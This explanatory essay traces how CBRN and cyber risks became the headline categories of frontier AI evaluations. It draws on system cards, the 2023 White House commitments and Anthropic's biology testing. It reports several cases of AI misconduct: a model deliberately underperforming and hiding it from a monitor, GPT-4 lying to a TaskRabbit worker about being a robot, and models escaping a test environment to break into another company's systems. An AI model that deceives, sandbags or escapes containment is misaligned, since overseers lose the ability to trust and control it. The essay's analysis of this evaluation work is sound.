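# Why frontier AI evaluations put CBRN weapons and cyberattacks first: the policy and institutional origins

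## What are CBRN and cyber evaluations, and in what sense do they come first?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one before release to find out what harm it could help people do. They give special weight to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and to cyberattacks, meaning break-ins to computer systems and sabotage of them. Government institutes in Britain and the United States run similar tests. The priority took shape over about four years, from small expert trials of unreleased models in 2022 and 2023 to the laws and orders of 2025 and 2026. It is still unclear how much the choice was based on evidence about AI and how much on the existing concerns of national-security officials.

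### Basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at least as capable as the strongest models already released. One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. Because the same model can draft a letter, discuss virology and write software, its developer cannot infer from the model's intended use how others might use it.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. Testers usually run it with the model's safeguards reduced or removed, because refusals hide the model's capabilities. For example, in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about hands-on biological know-how, below the 80% level of concern. The score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers.

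One biology test in the same card uses 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments, supplied by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with a picture, and offers between four and ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Thirty-six virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score, and Astra scored 55.78%. That is good evidence that the model knows things virologists learn through lab work, but a written test can't show whether a beginner could grow a virus with the model's help.

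One cyber test, which the company calls Sandbox Bench, has 22 challenges. In each, the model receives the source code of a piece of software and an isolated copy to attack. It proves that it has broken in by recovering a "flag", a protected piece of data inside the copy. Astra recovered the flag in 10 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in one. The model carries out a small attack in this test, whereas the virology test consists only of questions about one part of a much longer process. Cyber tests therefore tend to resemble the real harm more closely.

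In red-teaming, people take an attacker's role and look for what they can make a system do. They may test a model's abilities or its safeguards. Four private organisations tried to "jailbreak" Astra, or talk it out of its refusals on biology and hacking, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. Software now also does much of this work. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that drew out help with attack code, and the company then added countermeasures.

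Uplift is how much better someone does a harmful task with the model than with other tools, such as an internet search. Measured uplift depends heavily on the task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes two studies with different results. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants did practical laboratory work, and access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether they completed a multi-stage task.

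Uplift also depends on who is asking. A state with a nuclear programme might gain something from advice on centrifuges, but a private person would still have no centrifuges or uranium. CSIS therefore counts an impressive skill as a dangerous capability only if it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm for a particular kind of actor.

### What "first" means

CBRN and cyber come first in the sense that they are headline categories, meaning that a test result in either can lead a developer to add safeguards or hold back a model. The developer sets a level of dangerous capability in advance, called a capability threshold, and promises stronger protection for any model that reaches it. A frontier safety framework is the document that links these thresholds to tests and safeguards. Frameworks differ in how strictly they bind the company.

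Developers make no such promise about other tests. They measure how often a model gives bad advice about self-harm, shows bias or gets facts wrong. They publish the scores and try to improve them, usually without naming a score at which they would delay the release. These reported categories can take up more of a system card than the headline ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, covers user wellbeing, honesty, the model's safeguards and its conduct as an agent, meaning a system that takes actions as well as answering.

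The list of headline categories varies slightly. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, the summary of tests under the company's safety framework lists chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions in ways that matter), but not cyber. Yet in September the company released one model in two forms, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair says that the general-use form, Claude Fable 5.1, has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A formal list of tests therefore doesn't show everything that shapes a release.

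### One system card, section by section

OpenAI's Astra card has seven sections of test results, numbered 4 to 10, with biology and hacking last. The table marks which results could change the release decision.

| Section | What OpenAI tested | Could the result change the release? |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Model safety | Replies to difficult requests, including ones about self-harm and violence; protection of users under 18; harmful images | No published level at which it would |
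| 5. Robustness | Resistance to jailbreaks and to malicious instructions hidden in web pages or emails | No published level, though attacks on the biology and cyber safeguards count again in section 10 |
| 6. Health | Quality of medical answers; conduct in long conversations about mental health | No published level |
| 7. Hallucinations | Factual errors | No published level |
| 8. Alignment | Whether the model respects limits and tells users the truth | Yes for use inside OpenAI; no published level for public release |
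| 9. Monitorability | Whether monitors can catch misconduct from the model's reasoning and actions | No published level |
| 10. Preparedness: biology and chemistry | Help with known or new biological threats | Yes. Astra reached "High", which requires safeguards |
| 10. Preparedness: cyber | Finding and exploiting unknown security flaws | Yes. Astra reached "Critical", and the release changed |
| 10. Preparedness: AI self-improvement | Ability to do AI research | Yes, but Astra stayed below "High" |

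This card has no separate section on bias or on radiological and nuclear weapons, and its CBRN coverage is largely biological. The three categories in section 10 omit radiological and nuclear weapons. Chemical weapons have a minor part because the company judges the joint chemical and biological category by its biology tests, on the ground that a biological attack could be more severe.

The cyber result had the most visible consequences. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short statement for launch day, opens with the finding that Astra had crossed this line. The company encrypted stored copies of the model, isolated its test systems more strictly, paused internal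 work that did not meet the new rules, and began monitoring outside customers' use of tools through the model. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI had announced that only a group of testers would get the most advanced cyber abilities at first. It went ahead with the release because its leadership judged the safeguards sufficient.

Results in the reported categories had no comparable effect. On 22 September OpenAI added a cheaper model, GPT-6 Sol, to the card. Sol scored 3.8 points lower than its predecessor on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that its answers had become much shorter. By contrast, Sol's "High" rating in biology and cyber meant it needed the same safeguards as the previous generation.

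Astra's reasoning was much harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the spoiled answers, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company called this trend serious but released Astra anyway, saying it had done better in the alignment tests. Alignment results therefore counted in the decision to release the model publicly, although there was no published threshold for how much. Results from some of those tests could also have blocked the model outright before staff were allowed to use it widely.

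A developer without a threshold might still act on a terrible result. OpenAI writes that it runs its tests on self-harm and similar subjects without outer safeguards so that the model itself meets a "safety bar". It may well hold back a model that falls below that bar. But it does not publish the bar, so outsiders cannot check whether a given score should have held a model back.

The headline categories also leave room for judgement. Biology got its "High" rating as a precaution, after Astra passed the line on three of four tests, two of which the company now thinks may be too easy to be informative. On cyber, the security firm Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. But the company's own experts watched the model break out of a widely used browser's protections. It took 29 hours against a build that lacked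 some defences and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official version. The Critical rating rests more on this demonstration than on Astra's failures in Irregular's tests, which seems reasonable for a threshold about what a model can do at its best.

### What the industry says these tests cover

OpenAI's three headline categories closely match general industry practice, which the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the largest AI developers, describes in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. According to the Forum, the assessments look for capabilities that could raise the risk of very severe harm, "especially those related to national security". They typically cover help with CBRN weapons, automation of sophisticated cyberattacks, and autonomous AI research. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people or escape their control.

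The Forum distinguishes three methods. A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an older one whose risk the developer has already judged. OpenAI used this method for GPT-6 Luna, its smallest model of the season. Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every biology test for the High threshold, so the company did not run the harder set. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model removes an obstacle that experts think stops most attackers. The virology questions are an example, since OpenAI's working assumption is that practical laboratory skill is a main obstacle for novices. In a threat simulation, people or models work through a large part of an attack in safe conditions. For example, some novices might use the model while others work without it. This method costs the most and relies least on guesses about which obstacle matters.

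All three methods test for risks in a category that has already been chosen. According to the Forum, developers first choose broad areas of risk through threat modelling, which means working out with specialists who might do what and how, and then turn to testing. A high score in virology can show that a model has become more dangerous in that field, but not that virology deserved a threshold more than some other subject without one.

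### Four kinds of evidence

"The choice reflected evidence" could mean at least four things.

The most direct kind of evidence about a model comes from seeing it perform the harmful act, or a close stand-in for it, as with Astra's attack on the browser. Such evidence doesn't show whether criminals could get past the safeguards to achieve the same result, or whether they would want to.

A measured trend comes from a series of tests over time. According to CSIS, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models can complete on their own was doubling every few months. Such a trend gives a reason to act before models have the ability in question, though that reason is only as strong as the assumption that the trend will continue.

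Recorded incidents are events outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated environment during a cyber evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An incident shows that something can happen, but it comes too late to prevent the first case, which is a serious drawback when the first case might be an epidemic.

The remaining kind is reasoning from the severity of a rare event. In its simplest form, it multiplies the event's probability by the loss it would cause. For example, a hypothetical one-in-ten-thousand chance of a million deaths has an expected toll of 100, the same as an accident certain to kill 100 people. The arithmetic is sound and can justify precautions against something that has never happened. But nobody has measured the probability, and if it is actually a hundred times smaller, the expected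 toll falls to one.

A choice can rest on one of these without the others. For nuclear weapons it rests mainly on severity, because the materials and plants remain out of an ordinary person's reach whatever a model explains. The case for biology rests on severity and high test scores, but the laboratory trial that CSIS cites found no significant effect, and CSIS's account of the field includes no incident like the one at Hugging Face. Factual errors, by contrast, are well documented. OpenAI builds its test for them from real conversations in which users complained of a mistake, but no error rate triggers a safeguard.

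The break-in at Hugging Face is a good reason to keep cyber among the headline categories now, but it happened too late to have been a reason for putting cyber there in 2023.

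## What did developers test for before governments set categories?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before the White House announced a set of safety commitments by AI companies. The company decided for itself what to test. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* lists twelve risks:

- hallucinations
- harmful content, such as hate speech or advice on self-harm
- harms of representation, allocation and quality of service, which cover bias and unequal performance
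- disinformation and influence operations
- proliferation of conventional and unconventional weapons
- privacy
- cybersecurity
- risky emergent behaviours, such as a model gathering power or resources
- interactions with other systems
- economic impacts
- acceleration, meaning a race between developers that lowers safety standards
- overreliance, when users trust the model too much

OpenAI wrote that these twelve risks overlapped and that it did not intend the list as an ideal or hierarchical classification. The accompanying technical report (OpenAI, 2023) summarised the card as covering bias, disinformation, over-reliance, privacy, cybersecurity and proliferation, in that order. None of the twelve risks had a capability threshold.

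OpenAI said it spent six months on safety work before the release partly because it feared accelerating a race. It also recruited forecasters with good track records, who predicted that delaying another six months would ease the race, but the company launched without that delay.

### How OpenAI chose its experts

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month. More than 50 took part. Most worked in fairness, alignment research, trust and safety (the policing of online platforms), disinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education or healthcare.

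OpenAI gave two main reasons for choosing these fields. Researchers had already observed some of the risks in earlier AI systems, and users were becoming more interested in applying language models in some of the fields. The first reason fits bias and disinformation well, because there was already published research on both. Neither reason obviously explains the choice of nuclear weapons. OpenAI probably also considered how severe the harm could be, though it did not say so.

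OpenAI first tested the areas it guessed were riskiest and adjusted as results came in, so the choice of experts mattered a good deal. The company acknowledged that the experts tended to have advanced degrees or industry experience, and ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought its way of finding them probably favoured risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

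OpenAI later recruited more widely. Its *GPT-4o System Card* reports that more than 100 outside testers worked on that model in 2024, and that together they spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. This partly corrects the bias in language and geography, but not necessarily the bias towards the concerns of academics and AI companies.

### What the GPT-4 tests found

OpenAI built automated tests for types of content its rules prohibited, such as hate speech and advice on self-harm, and used the scores to compare versions of the model during training. Its findings on weapons and hacking came instead from experts who questioned the model and judged its answers.

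The weapons specialists covered all four parts of CBRN. They put a set of questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that the model shortened research, in some cases by several hours without any loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the model would be most useful to people without formal scientific training. But many answers were too vague to use or contained errors, especially the longer ones, and an attacker would still need materials and laboratory equipment. OpenAI therefore judged that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough to let someone acquire a weapon. The specialists did not estimate how likely anyone was to use the model for that purpose.

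Gaulkin (2023) interviewed one of the testers, Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*. Kahn had spent about ten hours with the model, mostly using a version without safeguards. She found its detailed, procedural answers "a little bit novel" but was not alarmed. John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, doubted that research was the biggest obstacle for someone who wanted a weapon of mass destruction, though he worried about the time a model could save. Gaulkin also reported that nobody had rigorously compared the model's speed with other methods. The time savings are therefore an informal result, based on questions the testers chose themselves.

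The results on hacking were weaker still. GPT-4 could explain some security flaws if the program was short enough to read in one go, but it was poor at writing code to exploit them. When the tester supplied background on the target, it could draft a convincing phishing email, a message that tricks someone into giving up access. Existing tools were better at finding new flaws and at other complex work.

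By comparison, the disinformation testers thought GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor. If OpenAI had chosen its headline categories from these results alone, it would have had more reason to include disinformation than cyber. Yet by 2026 OpenAI had a threshold for cyber and none for disinformation. In 2023, the argument for cyber had to be based on what later models might do or how much damage an attack could cause.

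OpenAI also gave early access to GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that tested whether the model could copy itself to new computers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. OpenAI had this risk tested even though it called the risk speculative. ARC connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. In one task, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get help with a test designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. GPT-4 could not complete the whole process of copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but ARC had neither the final version nor permission to train the model further for the task.

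### Anthropic's biology tests

Anthropic started with a single subject, biology. It approached Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, which began working with AI developers in February 2023. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (July 2023) describes the biology work as a "test project" for a method the company also wanted to use on other topics. Biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months questioning a model that lacked the public version's monitoring and enforcement tools.

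Rocco Casagrande, Gryphon's executive chair and a former UN weapons inspector, described the method to a US Senate forum that December. He also took a box of test tubes into a White House briefing on the subject, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024). Casagrande (2023) explains in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* that his team wrote several dozen questions about gaps in knowledge that could stop someone from developing a biological weapon. They asked each question at least ten times because a language model's answers can vary. The models got almost every question right at least once, and some critical ones right nearly every time.

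Requiring only one correct answer across repeated attempts is a generous standard. Suppose a model answers a question correctly one time in five. The chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But Anthropic noted that causing harm often requires many accurate pieces of information. If a plan depended on seven such answers and the user took the first reply each time, the chance that all seven were right would be 0.2⁷, or one in 78,125. An expert could spot a wrong answer and ask again, but a novice often could not. The questions that models answered correctly nearly every time are therefore more worrying than the ones they got right once.

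With the developers' help, Gryphon also tested versions that simulated the performance of models from several months or a year earlier, asking more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. The earlier versions did significantly worse. This comparison is the strongest evidence in the project because it uses the same questions for each model, and it shows that the models' knowledge was growing quickly. Casagrande thought that a study done a year earlier would probably have found little risk, and that models able to give real help might be available a year later.

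Anthropic judged the added risk from its models "likely small today" but growing fairly fast. It warned that AI without safeguards might make serious misuse possible within two to three years (roughly mid-2025 to mid-2026), rather than five or more. The laboratory trial that CSIS describes is evidence against the earliest of these dates, at least for practical work. Anthropic was also warning about models without safeguards, and by July 2023 it had already changed its training and added filters to its public model to block harmful answers.

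Casagrande acknowledged that no one had yet run a large enough experiment to show how much language models would help an attacker compared with ordinary sources of information. A small planning exercise that the RAND Corporation ran with his team had found no significant difference in the scientific parts of the plans. Anthropic and Gryphon kept the details of their findings private for security reasons, so outsiders could not check the questions or the scoring and had to take the seriousness of the results largely on trust.

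Anthropic gave other reasons for this line of work besides the evidence. It wrote that governments were "naturally familiar" with national security, which made it a field where they and AI companies could work together, and that security agencies already had experts who could help design tests. It saw deception as a risk for later. The company had also lobbied for the White House commitments, which came five days before it published these findings, and it was briefing officials on the details. So developers were influencing the government's priorities while also responding to them.

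By November, Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* was calling for closer attention to people from the many other fields where language models were useful. It also noted that a late-1990s US law against sharing bomb instructions in narrow circumstances had apparently done little good. Casagrande replied that the models were developing extremely fast and were far more capable than he had expected. Anthropic later defended the priority on more general grounds, arguing that an attack would have severe consequences and was becoming more plausible.

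### Older concerns about dual-use science

Anthropic could find biosecurity experts to hire because governments and scientists had worried about the misuse of biology for decades. Knowledge or a technique is "dual use" if it can serve peaceful or hostile purposes. Biologists call work with a serious potential for misuse "dual use research of concern." According to *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, the vast majority of dual-use discussion over the past two decades has focused on biology and advanced AI. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) applied the biologists' vocabulary to AI in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*.

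International law also treats these weapons as a special case. A treaty banning biological weapons came into force in 1975, and one banning chemical weapons followed in 1997. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) points out that the biological treaty has no verification system or effective process for reviewing new science, so member states have to keep watch on their own initiative. In 2014 Switzerland started a conference series for this purpose, organised by a university research centre and the country's national laboratory for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, in Spiez.

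In 2021 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, was invited to speak about how people might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's software designed new molecules and normally penalised those it predicted would be toxic. For the talk, Fabio Urbina and his colleagues changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity. In under six hours the software produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. It also predicted that some of the new molecules would be more toxic than any publicly known agent.

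Urbina and his colleagues published the experiment in 2022, and officials noticed it quickly. In his slides *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins, the company's chief executive, lists the contacts that followed. They include White House science and security staff in March 2022, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency in August, and the FBI, by telephone. Officials therefore knew of the link between AI and chemical weapons a year before GPT-4 came out.

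*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, notes that none of the 40,000 molecules was made or tested. The experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the software, but not that the new molecules were as toxic as predicted. Brackmann and colleagues add that an attacker would find the older agents easier to make, because chemists already know how to produce them. They also mention 3D printing. Arms-control experts had feared that people could use it to make weapons equipment and so get round export controls, but the technology had not developed that way.

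Urbina's software was also a specialist design tool rather than a chatbot. In the nearest equivalent among the GPT-4 tests, a tester connected the model to chemistry software and used it to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. OpenAI warned that someone could do the same with dangerous compounds. GPT-4 mainly coordinated other tools, so the result is better evidence of what the combination could do than of the model's own knowledge of chemistry.

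### Nine dangerous capabilities

In May 2023, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities and nonprofits proposed a more general approach in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023). They wanted developers to check what harm a model could do and, separately, whether it was inclined to do it. They gave a non-exhaustive list of nine dangerous capabilities, three of which correspond to headline categories in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra.

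| Capability in 2023 | What the model could do | Place in the Astra card of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find and exploit flaws in computer systems while avoiding detection | Headline category |
| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to existing weapons or help to build new ones | Headline category for biological and chemical weapons |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, or speed up the work of people who do | Headline category, as AI self-improvement |
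| Deception | Make people believe false statements and keep up the pretence | No headline category; OpenAI tests honesty under alignment |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change people's beliefs or get them to act against their principles | No headline category |
| Political strategy | Plan how to gain and use political influence | No headline category |
| Long-horizon planning | Make and adapt plans with many steps | No headline category |
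| Situational awareness | Tell whether it is in training, under test or in public use | No headline category |
| Self-proliferation | Escape, earn money and run copies of itself | No headline category |

Other companies choose different categories. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 4.8 includes high-stakes misalignment, which is closer to the concerns about deception and escape. Some capabilities without their own category also contribute to the capabilities tested in the main categories. For instance, a model that plans badly over many steps will struggle to carry out a long cyberattack.

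Shevlane and colleagues selected risks by their scale, giving tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of extreme harm. Serious disruption of the social and political order also qualified, including "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse". Persuasion could therefore meet their standard, as weapons could, and Google DeepMind was already testing for manipulation. In one game, the model had to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. This standard cannot explain why OpenAI later set thresholds for weapons and hacking but not for persuasion. One possible reason is that it is easier to tell whether a cyberattack has succeeded than whether public debate has become worse.

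In focusing on extreme harm, the paper left out failures by models that are simply bad at important tasks, because the researchers thought existing tests of accuracy and reliability suited them better. It also left out harms that depend heavily on wider social and economic forces, because testing a model reveals less about those. Tests already existed for bias, truthfulness and toxic language. The researchers wanted to add to these tests and didn't claim that the older problems mattered less.

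Their case for the new tests rested mostly on what future models might do. They cited a 2022 survey in which 36% of AI researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey measured expert opinion and did not identify which capability would cause the catastrophe. They also warned that testers could miss dangers nobody had anticipated, which is a problem for any fixed list, including their own. They asked governments to require outside audits of highly capable models, but did not specify which of the nine capabilities auditors should check first.

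## How did the White House commitments of July 2023 rank the risks?

Two months after that paper appeared, the White House published a list that did put some risks ahead of others. On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments. The full text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, has three parts, on safety, security and trust.

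In the first commitment, the companies promised to red-team major new models themselves and to bring in independent experts. They would give "significant attention" to five matters, in this order:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as ways a system could make it easier to develop, design, acquire or use a weapon
- cyber capabilities, such as help with finding security flaws, exploiting them or using them in an operation
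- the effects of connecting a model to other systems and tools, including control of physical systems
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

The White House listed the five risks without numbering them or explaining their order, and the companies promised to give "significant attention" to all of them. Other passages are better evidence of a ranking. The heading of the first commitment gives "bio, cyber" as its examples of national-security concerns. The text below it gives three reasons for red-teaming: successful products, public confidence and protection against "significant national security threats".

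The White House's public fact sheet was more direct. It names biosecurity and cybersecurity among "the most significant sources of AI risks", and then adds AI's "broader societal effects". Staff at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reproduced the fact sheet with their comments in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

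The list omits nuclear weapons, although specialists had already questioned GPT-4 about them for OpenAI. It does include radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The White House did not explain why it left out nuclear weapons, but it may have thought a chatbot would be little help to anyone without the materials to make them.

Even in 2023, the two leading risks did not have quite the same status. The entry on cyber has a qualification that the entry on weapons lacks. Companies were to bear in mind that the same capabilities could help defenders and "might be appropriate to include in a system". A developer could therefore find a strong hacking ability during testing and decide to keep it. This is reasonable, since software companies need to find flaws in their own products to repair them.

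### Bias, privacy and disinformation

Bias appears in three of the eight commitments. The companies promised to test for it, to discuss it in public reports on new models, and to "prioritize research" on avoiding it. Privacy comes up as a risk only in the commitment on research. The companies did not name a bias or privacy score at which they would delay a release.

The preamble mentions a duty to make sure products are safe, but none of the eight commitments contains a capability threshold, even for biology or hacking. A company could have found that its model helped with biological weapons and released it anyway without breaking any specific promise, as long as it had done the red-teaming and published a report. Companies agreed on which risks to test for, but developers linked the results to release decisions only later, in their own frameworks.

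In its fact sheet, the White House justified research on bias and privacy by citing AI's "track record", which it said showed how insidious and widespread these dangers were. It cited no track record for biology or hacking, so those risks presumably came first because of the scale of the possible harm.

Disinformation is not among the five matters for red-teaming, although GPT-4 had performed strongly at producing it in OpenAI's tests. The White House dealt with deceptive content mainly through a commitment to watermark or otherwise label AI-generated material. That commitment covers sound and images but not text, so it leaves out written propaganda. Caleb Withers of CNAS called the exclusion of text a missed opportunity, because the most powerful systems generally worked with text.

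The commitments on particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model already released. Tim Fist, also at CNAS, noted that this seemed to exclude narrower systems. Yet some of the evidence for the biological and chemical risk came from such systems. Withers supported the White House's emphasis by citing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, and the drug-discovery software that Urbina's team had redirected towards toxic molecules. He also cited a system built on GPT-4 that could plan chemistry experiments, which was closer to the models the companies had agreed to test.

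CNAS staff had doubts about enforcement too. Fist wanted companies to be able to prove that they had kept their promises. Paul Scharre, the think tank's director of studies, objected that companies could still publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as long as they considered the security risks first. After Meta published the weights of Llama 2 that month, a version without safeguards appeared online within a day. So even if a company tested a model for biological risks and added safeguards, other people could remove them once the weights were public.

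### The box of test tubes

According to Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* (2024), Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific demonstrated the biological risk to officials in April 2023, three months before the commitments. He brought a box into the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the West Wing, with test tubes of synthetic DNA inside. The DNA was the unassembled ingredients of a pathogen, which he had chosen with a chatbot's help. Casagrande called the box a stunt. Officials also heard that the chatbot had recommended where to release a pathogen.

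Journalists disagree about which chatbot suggested the pathogen. *Biological weapons from AI?* (Chemjobber, 2024) quotes Bloomberg's written article, which says Claude suggested it and gave tips on buying the DNA. Casagrande asked Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, to buy the DNA, then assembled the box himself. Anthropic, his client, left him free to brief the government.

The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) instead reports that Esvelt asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death, and that it gave accurate instructions, including what to buy. In this version, Esvelt packed the test tubes himself, and an unnamed colleague took the box to the White House.

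Both versions could be partly right, since Casagrande's team tested several models and Esvelt might have asked ChatGPT about a pathogen that Claude had already suggested. But the accounts conflict over who packed the box. Bloomberg's reporter spoke to several people who had been at the meeting, while the Times spoke to Esvelt, so each may have the better account of a different part of the story. Which chatbot was used would have made little difference to officials worried about chatbots in general, but it affects how one sees Anthropic's role, because in Bloomberg's version the company let an outside expert warn the government about its own product.

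The chemistry blogger Chemjobber thought the box Casagrande brought proved very little, because synthetic DNA is not infectious until someone with laboratory skills turns it into a working pathogen. Chemjobber also thought an attacker would probably learn more from a university library than from a chatbot. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed scientists from the former American and Soviet weapons programmes, told Semafor that the work takes several kinds of specialist, whose hands-on experience a model cannot replace.

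The objection seems right about the box. The box showed that someone could buy the DNA, but the buyer, at least in Bloomberg's version, was an MIT scientist, the kind of customer a careful supplier would expect. A terrorist might have had more trouble, although Bloomberg also reported that some suppliers checked their customers less strictly and that the chatbot could advise on finding them. The box also did not show that the chatbot did better than a search engine. Gryphon's comparison of older and newer models was better evidence, but probably less memorable for the officials in the room.

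Bloomberg reporter Riley Griffin said Casagrande "really struck the imagination of Washington". Her reporting suggested that these first briefings started a large government effort on biological risk. But she did not claim that the briefings determined the wording of the July commitments, and the White House already knew about the subject from its contact with Urbina's company in 2022.

The reason cyber came second is less clear. In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House then held another meeting, at the companies' request, on "cybersecurity threats and best practices". The White House did not specify whether these were attacks carried out with AI or attacks on the companies' own systems. The commitments cover both, since the companies promised to test their models' hacking abilities and to protect unreleased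 weights from theft.

### What Anthropic told the Senate

Anthropic had lobbied for these commitments and saw national security as an area governments already knew. It also called for national-security testing by impartial third parties that could protect sensitive information. It expected the work to help with more distant risks, because developers would learn to identify and measure capabilities that a model should not have.

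Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a fuller argument at a Senate hearing on AI regulation on 25 July, four days after the announcement. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted risks by when he expected them to arrive. Bias, privacy violations, copyright problems, factual errors and misinformation were already present or about to be. In two to three years, AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction, particularly through biology. Later, systems that acted on their own might become hard to control and, at the extreme, threaten humanity.

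Amodei wanted misuse of biology, computer systems and radiological materials to have "top priority in testing", because of "the mix of imminence and severity of threat". He said the tests "could also cover" bias, misinformation, privacy, child safety and copyright. Biology came first because he considered the danger both fairly close and very severe. If he had ranked the risks by imminence alone, bias would have come before biology, since by his own account bias was already a problem and the serious biological danger was still years away. Loss of control over AI would have ranked higher on severity alone, but Amodei thought it too abstract and distant for policymakers to tackle directly, and suggested that dealing with nearer dangers would be good practice for it.

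His argument therefore depended heavily on the estimate of two to three years. Existing models could fill in difficult steps in misusing biology only "incompletely and unreliably", but Amodei expected later ones to supply the rest, unless developers added safeguards, because AI was improving so quickly. He proposed a rough measure of a system's power:

power ≈ number of chips × speed of each chip × efficiency of the algorithms

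By his figures, the number of chips used to train a model grew two to five times a year, their speed doubled every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency roughly doubled each year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of about 5.7 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 400 times over two years. If the trend held, later models would very likely be much more capable. But the calculation covers only the resources that go into training, so it is no basis for predicting which skills will improve most, or whether a model will be able to supply the last missing step in making a weapon.

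Anthropic's study covered only biology. Amodei wrote of the other fields, "we suspect that similar misuse may be possible", so his case for cyber testing rested largely on analogy with biology. He was also imprecise about nuclear weapons, listing nuclear technology among his concerns but radiological materials among his priorities for testing. Similar imprecision could explain why the White House list omitted nuclear weapons.

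Amodei told the senators that Anthropic had briefed government officials and private research institutes, "all of whom found our results disquieting", and offered the senators a private briefing too. He noted that Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had raised similar concerns before the Senate on 8 March. That was before Casagrande took his box to the White House, so concern about AI and biology had reached Congress separately.

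National security also shaped Amodei's other recommendations. He first recommended keeping chipmaking equipment, chips and trained models away from "bad actors" to preserve America's lead in AI. He then asked for laws requiring all new models to pass safety tests before release, and accepted that strict standards might slow the industry substantially. That makes his testimony harder to dismiss as simple self-interest, although the laws would also have applied to Anthropic's competitors.

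### From seven companies to the G7

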